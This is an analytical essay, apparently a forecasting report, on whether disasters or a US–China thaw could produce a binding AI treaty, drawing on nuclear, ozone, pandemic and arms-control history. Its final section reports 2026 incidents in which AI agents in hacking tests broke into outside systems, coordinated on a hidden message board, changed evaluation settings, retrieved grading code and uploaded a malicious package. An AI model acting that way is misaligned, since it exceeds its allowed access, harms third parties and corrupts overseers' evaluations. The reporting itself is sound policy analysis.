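In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima plant, and more than 160,000 people fled. That September the IAEA's 151 members unanimously endorsed an action plan on nuclear safety (IAEA, 2011). The plan was voluntary, and some members complained that it didn't go far enough (VOA, *IAEA Endorses Global Nuclear Safety Plan*, 2011).

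Russia and Switzerland had wanted safety standards and peer reviews to be compulsory, but China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty (Hibbs 2015, *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*). Switzerland tried again in December 2013, proposing an amendment to the 1994 convention that would require new plants to avoid releases that cause long-term contamination and existing plants to make "appropriate safety improvements" toward the same goal. Countries with older reactors, above all the United States, argued that upgrades would be so expensive that many of the reactors would have to close.

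Diplomats told The Japan Times that the United States had derailed the proposal (*U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*, 2015). The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) states that the parties could not reach consensus. They instead adopted a declaration calling for "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements to existing plants.

This is a discouraging precedent for AI. Nuclear safety had an experienced international agency, a convention with 77 parties and a specific amendment ready to adopt. The amendment, which would have been costly for plants already in operation, still failed. The United States and China, whose consent matters most for an AI agreement, were among the governments that had rejected compulsory standards from the start. However, Fukushima did most of its damage inside Japan, so it put less pressure on other governments than Chernobyl had.

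### How two limits came about

The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of governments restricting a profitable industry in response to a disaster, or at least a scare. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985. The first paper reporting the ozone hole came out two months later, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*. The convention required no concrete controls, as the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP's) *Vienna Convention* explains, but it gave UNEP the power to start negotiating some. By 16 September 1987 negotiators had the Montreal Protocol ready to sign.

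The Montreal Protocol seemed unlikely at the time, though it looks almost inevitable in hindsight. Benedick, who led the American negotiators, recalls that few observers in 1986 and 1987 thought governments could agree on strong controls. In testimony to the US Senate, Benedick (2005) described European officials working from an instruction that a chemical company had drafted on its own letterhead, and an Indian diplomat who dismissed ozone loss as a "rich man's problem". A forecaster who polled those delegations in early 1986 would have thought a treaty very unlikely.

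The test ban is a closer parallel because it limited two rivals in something both valued. The Cuban Missile Crisis ended on 28 October 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline on 20 June 1963 and signed the test ban on 5 August. They had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, so the crisis helped them finish talks already under way. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but it allowed underground tests, which both countries used to keep developing their weapons. The Option Space suggests that these first bilateral steps helped lead to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and later arms control.

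### Six years after COVID-19, still nothing to sign

COVID-19 was the deadliest event in the table, yet governments took five years to agree on a text. WHO members decided to negotiate a pandemic treaty in December 2021, nearly two years after the outbreak began. They adopted the text on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of negotiations, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025) reports that delegates had approved it in committee the day before by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. Russia abstained, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025), and the United States stayed out.

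No country can sign the WHO pandemic agreement yet. Negotiators left the hardest part for an annex, under which countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and get fair access to the resulting vaccines and treatments. The agreement can't take effect without the annex, according to The Star's *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen-sharing dispute* (2026). In May 2026, members gave themselves up to another year, according to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026). In September, one of the original negotiators warned that delay could endanger the process, as reported in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). After two weeks of talks in November, a Brazilian ambassador told reporters that negotiators had made substantial progress on both sharing pathogens and access to vaccines and treatments,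 according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026), and the target is still May 2027.

### Do the five conditions explain the difference?

The Option Space proposes that a warning shot is more likely to produce an agreement when an institution already has the expertise and standing to bring governments together, the cause of the harm is clear, the harm crosses borders, political incentives align enough to overcome rivalry, and someone has a workable solution ready. The next table applies these five conditions to the six best-documented cases. Several entries are judgement calls.

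| Case | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Political alignment | Ready solution | Binding agreement within three years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for notice | Yes | Yes |
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Yes | No |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Not yet | Yes | Late | Partly | Yes |
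| Cuban Missile Crisis | Partly | Yes | Threatened only | Late | Yes | Yes |

Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and COVID-19 all fit well. The dispute over whether the COVID-19 virus came from an animal or a laboratory added to the hostility between the United States and China.

The ozone case doesn't fit the condition about causes. In October 1987, a month after the treaty was signed, scientists returned from the Antarctic with evidence that chlorine chemicals were mainly responsible for the ozone loss, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Benedick testified that during the negotiations the case for controls had rested on unproven theories. Industry's readiness is also debatable. The Option Space credits the chemical company DuPont with having profitable substitutes for CFCs before the deal, but in March 1988 DuPont's chairman refused three senators' request to stop making CFCs,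 then changed course three weeks later.

The missile crisis is also an imperfect example of a disaster leading to a treaty, since it harmed nobody outside the two blocs' armed forces and the fear of what might have happened was enough to prompt agreement. That is mildly encouraging for AI, because a near miss might have some of the same effect as a disaster. Fukushima doesn't fit the pattern for the opposite reason. It was a disaster with a clear cause, and there was an institution and a ready proposal, but no binding agreement followed.

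Political alignment is the only one of the five factors that matches the outcome in all six cases, but it is the least useful for forecasting. In the ozone talks, it appeared during the negotiations, after most observers had come to expect them to fail. If we can recognise alignment only once governments have agreed, saying that agreements need it is nearly circular.

Six cases are also too few to show which of the five yes-or-no conditions matter, because the conditions can combine in 32 ways. The Option Space itself calls them a rough map rather than a predictive model, which seems right. They work better as a list of things that could go wrong after an AI incident. The newsletter says a clear cause is likely to be especially hard to establish, because investigators might have to separate a model's own behaviour from its operator's choices and an attacker's interference. It also points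 out that AI has no equivalent of the IAEA.

### Agreements that needed no disaster

Governments have sometimes agreed to limits before any disaster occurred. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and lets each party inspect the others' stations. The signatories had just spent 18 months doing research there together during the International Geophysical Year. None of them had to give up much of military or commercial value, and the treaty froze their competing claims to territory instead of settling them.

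The Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature on 27 January 1967, bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit. Both superpowers gave up little by accepting the ban, because they already had missiles that could deliver warheads without putting them in orbit. They had also backed a 1963 UN resolution that called on states not to place nuclear weapons there.

Less famous examples suggest that agreement without a disaster tends to be slow. The IAEA recommended ways to protect nuclear material from theft in 1972. Governments adopted a convention on the subject in 1979, and it took effect in 1987. They agreed on an amendment in 2005, but Hibbs found that it still lacked the necessary ratifications ten years later. The Mine Ban Treaty took only 14 months to negotiate, but neither the United States nor China has joined it.

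Governments gave up options in Antarctica and in orbit that they didn't yet depend on. Advanced AI, by contrast, is already valuable to both the US and China, and The Option Space predicts that domestic competition and growing security concerns will make a preventive agreement harder. Still, these treaties are a reason to put the chance of an agreement without an incident above zero.

### Why four out of eight is not a base rate

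In the first table, a binding agreement followed half of the disasters and a limit followed a quarter. These rates are not reliable estimates of the odds after a disaster, because they mostly reflect how The Option Space picked its cases. It chose them partly because they varied in how much cooperation followed, which is a reasonable way to look for what affects cooperation.

Disasters that changed nothing internationally are easy to leave out of a table like this one. The collapse of China's Banqiao dam in 1975 killed tens of thousands of people and led to no treaty on dams. The Option Space names the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia as a case for future study. They may be more like an AI incident than anything in the table, and there is still no treaty limiting cyberattacks between states. If for every famous case there were five forgotten ones of similar size with no agreement, the success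 rate would fall from 50% to about 8%. Nobody has compiled the full list, so the true ratio is unknown.

The length of the delay depends on which event it is counted from. The test ban came nine months after the missile crisis, but the public campaign against nuclear testing grew after an American test in March 1954 showered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout, more than nine years before the ban. The ozone delay is 28 months if counted from the discovery of the hole and 13 years if counted from the first warning.

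Most of these agreements also concern things the great powers weren't competing over. No country gains an advantage by having more reactor accidents or a thinner ozone layer. Nuclear weapons are the exception, and the superpowers accepted a limit that let them keep building more of them.

To estimate the multiplier, a historian would need both a complete list of disasters and a count of agreements in comparable fields where no disaster had occurred.

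### What disasters speed up

Research that doesn't rely on these few treaties suggests something similar. In political science, a *focusing event* is a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws public and official attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland studied how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affected the agenda of the US Congress, and found that their influence depended heavily on whether organised groups were ready to use them. His work concerns domestic politics, where one legislature can act alone.

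*Disaster diplomacy*, a field associated with the researcher Ilan Kelman, studies how disasters affect relations between states or between the sides in a civil war. Its case studies include the earthquakes in Greece and Turkey. E-International Relations' *Does Disaster Diplomacy Improve Inter-State Relations?* reports the field's overall conclusion that disasters don't create new peace initiatives but can help a diplomatic process that already has some basis. Kelman's website, Disaster Diplomacy, gives the same summary. The effect usually lasts for weeks or months, after which a change of leader or an old grievance tends to matter more.

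Most of these studies concern natural hazards, which can create sympathy between enemies but give them nothing to regulate. An AI incident would at least involve the technology that an agreement would cover. Still, their finding closely matches the history of the treaties. After Chernobyl, governments turned existing guidelines into law. The missile crisis revived talks that had begun four years earlier, and the ozone hole was reported just after governments had authorised negotiations on a protocol.

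### The odds for notice and for limits

An AI incident should therefore most help agreement on measures Washington and Beijing are already discussing. In late 2026 these were the incident channel and dialogue they announced in September, which could become a formal duty to warn each other about dangerous AI failures. Such a duty would demand little of either government, and the hotline, the Chernobyl conventions and the revised health regulations all came within about two years of the crises that prompted them. If a serious AI incident visibly harmed several countries, a 50% to 60% chance of a firm notification agreement within two years seems reasonable. If the two governments blamed each other, as they did over COVID-19, the chance would be lower, perhaps 30%.

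Limits on AI development look much less likely. Both past examples followed years of work on limits specifically, and both left the parties an alternative: new chemicals in one case and underground tests in the other. The United States and China have no comparable negotiation on AI training, and a cap on the largest training runs would restrict what they are competing over. The chance of limits within three years of an incident seems to be around 10%, or perhaps 20% if official talks on limits had already begun. These are judgements informed by a few unusual cases, and someone could defend figures half or twice as large.

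The most likely outcome of an incident is a duty to report accidents, which wouldn't normally count as an agreement to control or monitor AI development and so wouldn't resolve the Metaculus treaty question. That favours the lower end of the earlier range, about a 32% chance of a qualifying treaty by 2035 if there is an incident. Most of that probability is on treaties that monitor AI development rather than cap it.

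## How much would better US–China relations raise the chance of an agreement?

After past disasters, governments have mostly sped up talks that already had some basis. Better US–China relations could provide that basis before a disaster happens, and they are a goal the two governments can choose to pursue, unlike an AI incident.

### What would count as a thaw

A thaw is a sustained improvement in relations, and it is hard to tell whether an improvement is sustained. Summits are easy to see and even to predict. On the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, 52 forecasters answering *Will Donald Trump and Xi Jinping next meet in person* ended up giving an 88% chance that the two would meet before 2026. They met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025.

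But leaders can meet without relations improving. In *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium*, Kelly and Hirson describe the outcome of Busan as a "tenuous" balance that rests on each side's ability to hurt the other. In NCAFP's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group calls it a "tactical truce". The truce followed a year in which both governments raised tariffs high enough to choke off trade and threatened export controls that could have paralysed supply chains.

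A truce like this can look like a thaw until something strains it. China suspended high-level military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), the two countries' leaders did not agree to resume them until November 2023.

Forecasters have more practice defining bad relations than good ones. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022), professional forecasters from Metaculus gave a 27% chance that Chinese troops would enter foreign or contested territory before 2028 and fight there with at least five deaths. They gave a 19% chance of a US–Chinese air or naval incident with military casualties. Even with these concrete criteria, they argued at length over how to count a deadly 2020 clash on China's border with India.

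A comparable test for a thaw might be three consecutive years in which the leaders meet, the trade truce holds, and neither government suspends a military or AI channel. Looser export controls would be further evidence. The years from 2022 to 2025 fail this test, and the period since Busan is too short to pass it. In September 2026, Wu reported, the two leaders extended the truce by only two months.

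### How better relations could help

The simplest way better relations could help is by getting leaders to spend more time on an agreement. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai write that presidential diplomacy plays an "irreplaceable" guiding role in the relationship. Officials on either side are unlikely to offer limits on a technology as valuable as AI unless their president wants a deal, and a scheduled summit gives those officials a deadline.

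Negotiators also need to know whom to call, what the other side means by its terms and which proposals are hopeless. They learn this through working channels, and they lose some of that knowledge each time a government cuts contact.

Better relations might also make governments more willing to accept inspections, since a government that expects sabotage or war has good reason to keep foreigners out of its most important facilities. This could be the most valuable effect for an agreement that sets real limits.

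Finally, a thaw widens the range of possible trades. China wants advanced AI chips and lower tariffs. The United States wants reliable supplies of rare earths, the metals that go into magnets, motors and weapons. A government that sees little to gain from an AI agreement alone might accept one as part of a larger deal.

### What warmer relations produced before 2026

In November 2023, the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI, along with 26 other countries and the European Union (South China Morning Post, *AI deal shows China and US can work together*). That month, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed that government experts should discuss those risks.

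The experts met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) calls the discussion "candid and constructive" and says the American side raised China's misuse of AI. China's account, quoted by RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, objects sternly to American "restrictions and pressure" on AI. The blog Geopolitechs summed up the meeting as "very limited consensus, no agreement or material outcome".

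The usual explanation is that the two sides came to discuss different things. According to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its chip controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, give a similar account. This explanation is somewhat oversimplified, because the White House's list of Chinese participants also includes the ministries for science and industry and the internet regulator. But the two sides did disagree over chips, and better-matched delegations would not have resolved that. Before the meeting, an American official told the South China Morning Post (2024) that technology protection was "not up for negotiation".

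The joint statement on human control of nuclear weapons came six months later, when Biden and Xi met in Lima. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024) that the two countries had made this statement for the first time. China had reportedly been reluctant to discuss nuclear arms at all for months beforehand, as GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* noted. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) adds that the two countries had co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions on AI and resumed several kinds of military talks.

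Then came the tariffs and export controls of 2025. The Geneva dialogue had no second round before the end of that year.

A partial thaw lasting about a year produced one meeting and one sentence about nuclear weapons. That is quick by diplomatic standards, and the Lima statement was real progress. But MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country's restraint depended on the other's. Each had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge, and the two governments negotiated only when and where to say so. An agreement to limit AI development would require both countries to do something they would not otherwise do.

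### Eleven forecasters and a survey about conflict

Only one published pair of forecasts comes close to isolating the effect of US–China relations. In Metaculus's Conditional Cup, 11 people put the chance of a treaty at 1% if TikTok was banned or its sale was forced, and at 5% otherwise. Taken literally, these forecasts imply that one hostile act would cut the chance of a treaty by a factor of five.

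I wouldn't put much weight on it.

With so few people, one or two changed answers could move either figure by several points. TikTok is also a poor measure of US–China relations, because Congress had its own reasons for acting against the app, and a forced sale could even be part of a bargain with Beijing. The low figures also suggest a short deadline.

The condition came true and no treaty followed, which fits the 1% forecast but would have fit a 10% forecast almost as well.

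By June 2026, a larger group of 144 people on Metaculus gave an unconditional 9% chance that the two countries would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. Trump and Xi had met in Beijing the month before, so at least some of these forecasters knew that relations were improving and still thought an agreement unlikely.

The Council on Foreign Relations' survey covered the opposite of a thaw, a US–China conflict. Brandt and Segal report that 53% of respondents thought such a conflict would fragment AI governance, and the same share thought it would concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands. These answers don't support the conclusion that better relations would make AI governance more unified.

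Peace may be necessary for an agreement but do little to produce one. Suppose a survey respondent gives an agreement a 20% chance if relations stay as they are and a 2% chance if there is a conflict. They would answer that conflict fragments governance whether they thought a thaw would raise the chance to 50%, or only to 22% because the real obstacle is verification.

Respondents also judged a bilateral US–China deal the most likely catalyst for a binding multilateral agreement. This supports the common view that any serious agreement needs both countries. But a US–China deal would itself count as an international agreement, and the survey did not cover what would lead to one.

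### Why inspections are hard to accept

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) helps explain what a thaw could and couldn't change. Arms races are expensive, so rivals should usually prefer a deal that saves money and leaves the balance of power the same. The standard explanation for why they don't make one is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman reply that countries can remove that fear by letting inspectors in, because with good enough monitoring neither side has to trust the other.

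Inspectors learn more than whether a country is complying. For example, a visit to check that a base holds no banned missiles can also reveal how to attack the base. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires revealing more than is safe, no deal is possible.

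Leaving out their discounting of future payoffs, the condition for deterring a would-be cheater is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] · S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret build-up succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches one that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, G is how much better off the cheater is after succeeding than after being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss of the reward, which includes λ because a build-up becomes visible once it succeeds.

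With invented numbers, let λ be 10%, S be 20, k be 1 and G be 60. Monitoring then has to catch at least 17% of attempts in each period. If success would bring a much larger advantage, with G at 150, the minimum rises to 67%. If inspections good enough to catch more than half of all attempts would expose too many secrets, a deal is possible when G is 60 but not when it is 150.

Advanced AI probably resembles the second case. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because ships are large, slow to build and easy to tell apart from civilian goods. A data centre is also large, but nobody can tell from the outside what AI is being trained there.

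### The part a thaw relieves

A thaw would mainly increase how much inspection each country could safely allow. Iraq in the 1990s shows how much hostility can reduce this. To confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up weapons of mass destruction, inspectors needed access to the presidential palaces and to the office that had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded him. But the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam obstructed inspectors even though, by 1996, there was nothing left to find. The same visits would have been far less dangerous to him if the United States had not been seeking his removal.

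Other secrets remain valuable even between friendly countries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown France how low British military stocks had fallen. Britain had promised to protect France, and British officials feared that the French would stop believing the promise.

AI developers have many secrets of this second kind. A training method is worth copying even if relations improve, and Chinese officials would have reason to protect model weights from American competitors as well as American spies. In the example above, a thaw that raised the safe ceiling from 50% to 70% would make a deal just possible, but raising it to 60% would not be enough.

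Coe and Vaynman name three things that ease the problem: a trusted third party to do the monitoring, better technology for monitoring from outside, and more open societies. Better relations could help the two governments agree on a third party, but they would not produce better monitoring technology and would probably do little to make China more open.

### Détente, Afghanistan and Gorbachev

The Cold War offers a rough test, because relations and monitoring both changed several times.

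| Negotiation | Relations at the time | How each side would check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze, 1964 | Improving after the missile crisis | No adequate method | No agreement |
| SALT I, 1969–72 | Détente | Satellites | Signed and took effect |
| SALT II, 1972–79 | Détente, then its collapse | Mainly satellites | Signed, never ratified |
| INF, 1980–83 | Hostile | Inspections anywhere, at any time | No agreement |
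| INF, 1985–87 | Improving | Limited inspections and a sensor | Signed and took effect |

SALT I, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, is the best evidence that a thaw can help bring about an agreement. It came during *détente*, the easing of US–Soviet tension in the 1970s. But the two governments had failed to agree on a similar freeze in 1964, a year after the hotline and the test ban, when relations were also improving. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by the time of SALT I let each side count the other's missile silos without permission.

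The American government also had reasons besides goodwill to negotiate. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) finds that the Nixon administration used the 1972 treaty on missile defences to pursue disarmament, stability and military advantage at once. This mix of aims gave people who distrusted Moscow a reason to support the treaty.

A rupture in relations can help prevent a signed treaty from being ratified, as it did with SALT II. Presidents Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in June 1979, after more than six years of talks. It was already in trouble in the US Senate when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. In January, Carter asked senators to put it aside, and they never voted on it. Both countries nevertheless kept to most of its limits until 1986. An AI treaty that was signed but never ratified would satisfy Metaculus's signature question but not its membership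 question.

The INF Treaty, which eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles, is the hardest to interpret. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites alone couldn't verify compliance. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections almost anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors would see too much. In the second round, American negotiators proposed intrusive inspections at only one production site. They also devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving the site without revealing the design of permitted ones.

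In the same years, the Soviet leadership under Mikhail Gorbachev decided that its generals were resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Having a new leader made that reassessment easier, so the better inspection plan doesn't fully explain the outcome.

Even then, the two sides did not trust each other. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) describes American officials still arguing in September 1987, three months before the signing, over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Vaynman argues that such doubt can help. A government that is 90% sure its rival will cheat won't bother to negotiate, but if a change of leader or domestic unrest lowers that to 50%, a heavily monitored deal becomes worth the risk. This requires less than a thaw, which suggests that forecasters should watch for political upheaval in either country as well as friendly summits.

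### Three reasons for doubt

Better relations may produce only agreements that require neither side to give up anything important. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that hostile states will not limit the weapons their political goals depend on, and that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process. If so, a thaw could make a treaty more likely and its enforcement weaker. Coe and Vaynman's cases count against the first argument, since the superpowers did accept limits that mattered when they could check compliance, but the warning about enforcement is harder to dismiss.

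An agreement can also improve relations. The SALT I agreements, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed at the 1972 Moscow summit, were as much a cause of détente as a result of it.

A thaw may also end before the two countries can finish negotiating. SALT I took about two and a half years to negotiate and SALT II about six and a half. Suppose relations have a 20% chance of breaking down each year, an invented but not unreasonable rate given the ruptures of 2022 and 2025. They would then have a 57% chance of lasting through talks as long as SALT I's and a 23% chance of lasting through talks as long as SALT II's. A breakdown in relations can also weaken agreements already in force. Russia suspended its part in the monitoring of New START, the last US–Russian nuclear treaty, a year after it invaded Ukraine, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts.

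### Can one worried country pay the other?

One reply to these doubts is that the two governments don't need to be equally worried. If only one feared advanced AI enough to want limits, it could offer the other something else in return. Washington could offer lower tariffs, for example, and Beijing could offer rare earths. These offers, which diplomats call *side-payments*, are a good reason to think a thaw matters, because making concessions to an enemy is politically difficult.

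*US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* makes a version of this case. It proposes a treaty whose limits would apply only once AI models came close to posing a global threat. That would make joining easier, since neither country would give up anything at first. The two would still have to agree on when the limits begin.

Chips are the most obvious thing China wants in return for an agreement, but many American analysts refuse to consider offering them. Singer says Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal, and MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept out of the AI talks entirely. Their position makes sense if the aim is to keep the talks going, because a dispute over chips contributed to the failure of the Geneva meeting. But it also rules out the most valuable thing the United States could offer. The United States sells some advanced chips to China,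 and according to Fudan University, it was moving from blanket restrictions toward selective approvals in May 2026. If it grants those approvals for commercial reasons, it can't also trade them for limits on AI.

Offering chips would also help China build the systems the agreement is meant to limit. Tariff relief wouldn't, and Washington could restore the tariffs if it caught China cheating.

Side-payments also can't solve the inspection problem. They can make a reluctant government want a deal, but no deal is possible if every adequate inspection would reveal too much.

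### What a thaw is worth

Nobody has published a forecast from which to calculate the effect, so any figure is a judgement. This estimate uses the 25% baseline for a treaty by 2035 and assumes a 40% chance that a thaw meeting the three-year test occurs in time. If a treaty is twice as likely with such a thaw as without one, its chance is about 36% with the thaw and 18% without.

An agreement seems about twice as likely with a thaw as without one, at 36% versus 18%. The superpowers signed nothing in the hostile first round of the INF talks, and it is hard to imagine Washington and Beijing accepting inspectors while they are cutting off each other's supplies. The failed freeze of 1964 and the thin results of 2023 and 2024 are evidence against a much larger multiplier. The thaw itself would account for perhaps half of the 18-point gap, and leaders' existing willingness to bargain over AI would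 account for the rest. Even with a thaw, the chance of binding limits on training would be well below 36% unless monitoring also improved.

A thaw might do more by changing how the two governments react to an AI incident. The earlier estimate of the chance of a notification agreement after an incident was much lower if the governments blamed each other. Officials who already have a working channel can at least share evidence about the cause before their governments assign blame.

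## What did the AI incidents and US–China summits of 2026 change?

In 2026, AI systems from four American companies broke into outside computer systems, and the presidents of the United States and China met three times between May and November. Both developments were weaker than the conditions forecasters usually have in mind, because the break-ins caused no mass harm and relations have not been good long enough to pass the three-year test for a thaw. Still, 2026 is the first year with both serious AI incidents and warmer relations, so it offers a partial test of the estimates for each.

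### The break-ins

In July, OpenAI was running a hacking test on AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a real platform where developers share AI models. In August, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

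OpenAI's own computers were also affected. OpenAI reported that on 19 July five agents, building on other agents' work, ran commands on its research machines, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

Other companies then disclosed similar cases. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during hacking tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done. CNN reported in August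 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", which seems fair because hundreds of agents did something serious that nobody had asked them to do. But the break-ins fall far short of the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold for a major incident (50 deaths or $100 billion of damage). They come closer to the 2023 workshop's "moderate AI catastrophe", which had no minimum for deaths or damage. Two forecasters could therefore disagree about whether the condition in their forecasts was met in 2026.

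All four developers responsible for the incidents were American and admitted what had happened, so Washington and Beijing had little reason to blame each other. That removed one of the main ways an incident can damage diplomacy. The US government could also treat the problem as a domestic one, and it mostly did.

### The companies asked for limits and got an accord

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

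In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Xi made a state visit to Washington midway through the pause.

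Industry leaders rarely ask for limits on their own industry so quickly. DuPont was still refusing to stop making CFCs six months after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol. A company gives up little by calling for a slowdown that would also bind its rivals, but these calls make it harder to argue that American industry would block any agreement.

In November, Amodei proposed American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Congress could pass this without consulting Beijing. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning it would let companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

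The White House chose a milder option, a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the companies signed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The accord does not cover any Chinese developer, so it is not an international agreement, but outside auditors could become useful if such an agreement ever needed verification.

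Britain made the most ambitious international proposal. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The G20 has an advantage over groups such as the G7 because both the United States and China belong to it. But it works by consensus and its declarations are not binding, so the compact would probably be a political statement unless those two governments wanted more.

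### Talks on a hotline came before the July break-in

The US and Chinese governments were already discussing an incident channel in the spring, so the appearance of one in September, after the July break-in, doesn't show that the break-in led to it.

According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials quietly explored reviving talks on an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. The officials attributed this to alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a powerful new model from Anthropic. The article also quotes someone who had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the Biden-era dialogue and found them uninterested, but who said that this had "all changed in the past few weeks".

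At the Beijing summit, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) in China Daily. So by the end of May, two months before the break-in, they had settled on a dialogue and at least one side wanted a hotline. The July break-in can explain only the firm decision to set up the channel, which they added between May and September, and ordinary diplomatic progress could explain that too.

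Mythos also matters for the forecasts because officials said they were reacting to what the model could do, before any of the summer's break-ins had happened. If a demonstration of new capabilities can get two rival governments talking, some of the effect that forecasters attribute to disasters may occur without a disaster. The pace of AI progress can cause both the incidents and the diplomacy.

Officials later gave more general reasons. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A hotline makes sense for that purpose, because a malfunctioning AI system that breaks into a foreign network could look like a deliberate attack. Bessent's explanation fits the July break-in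 well, but it would have made just as much sense in May, before the break-in happened.

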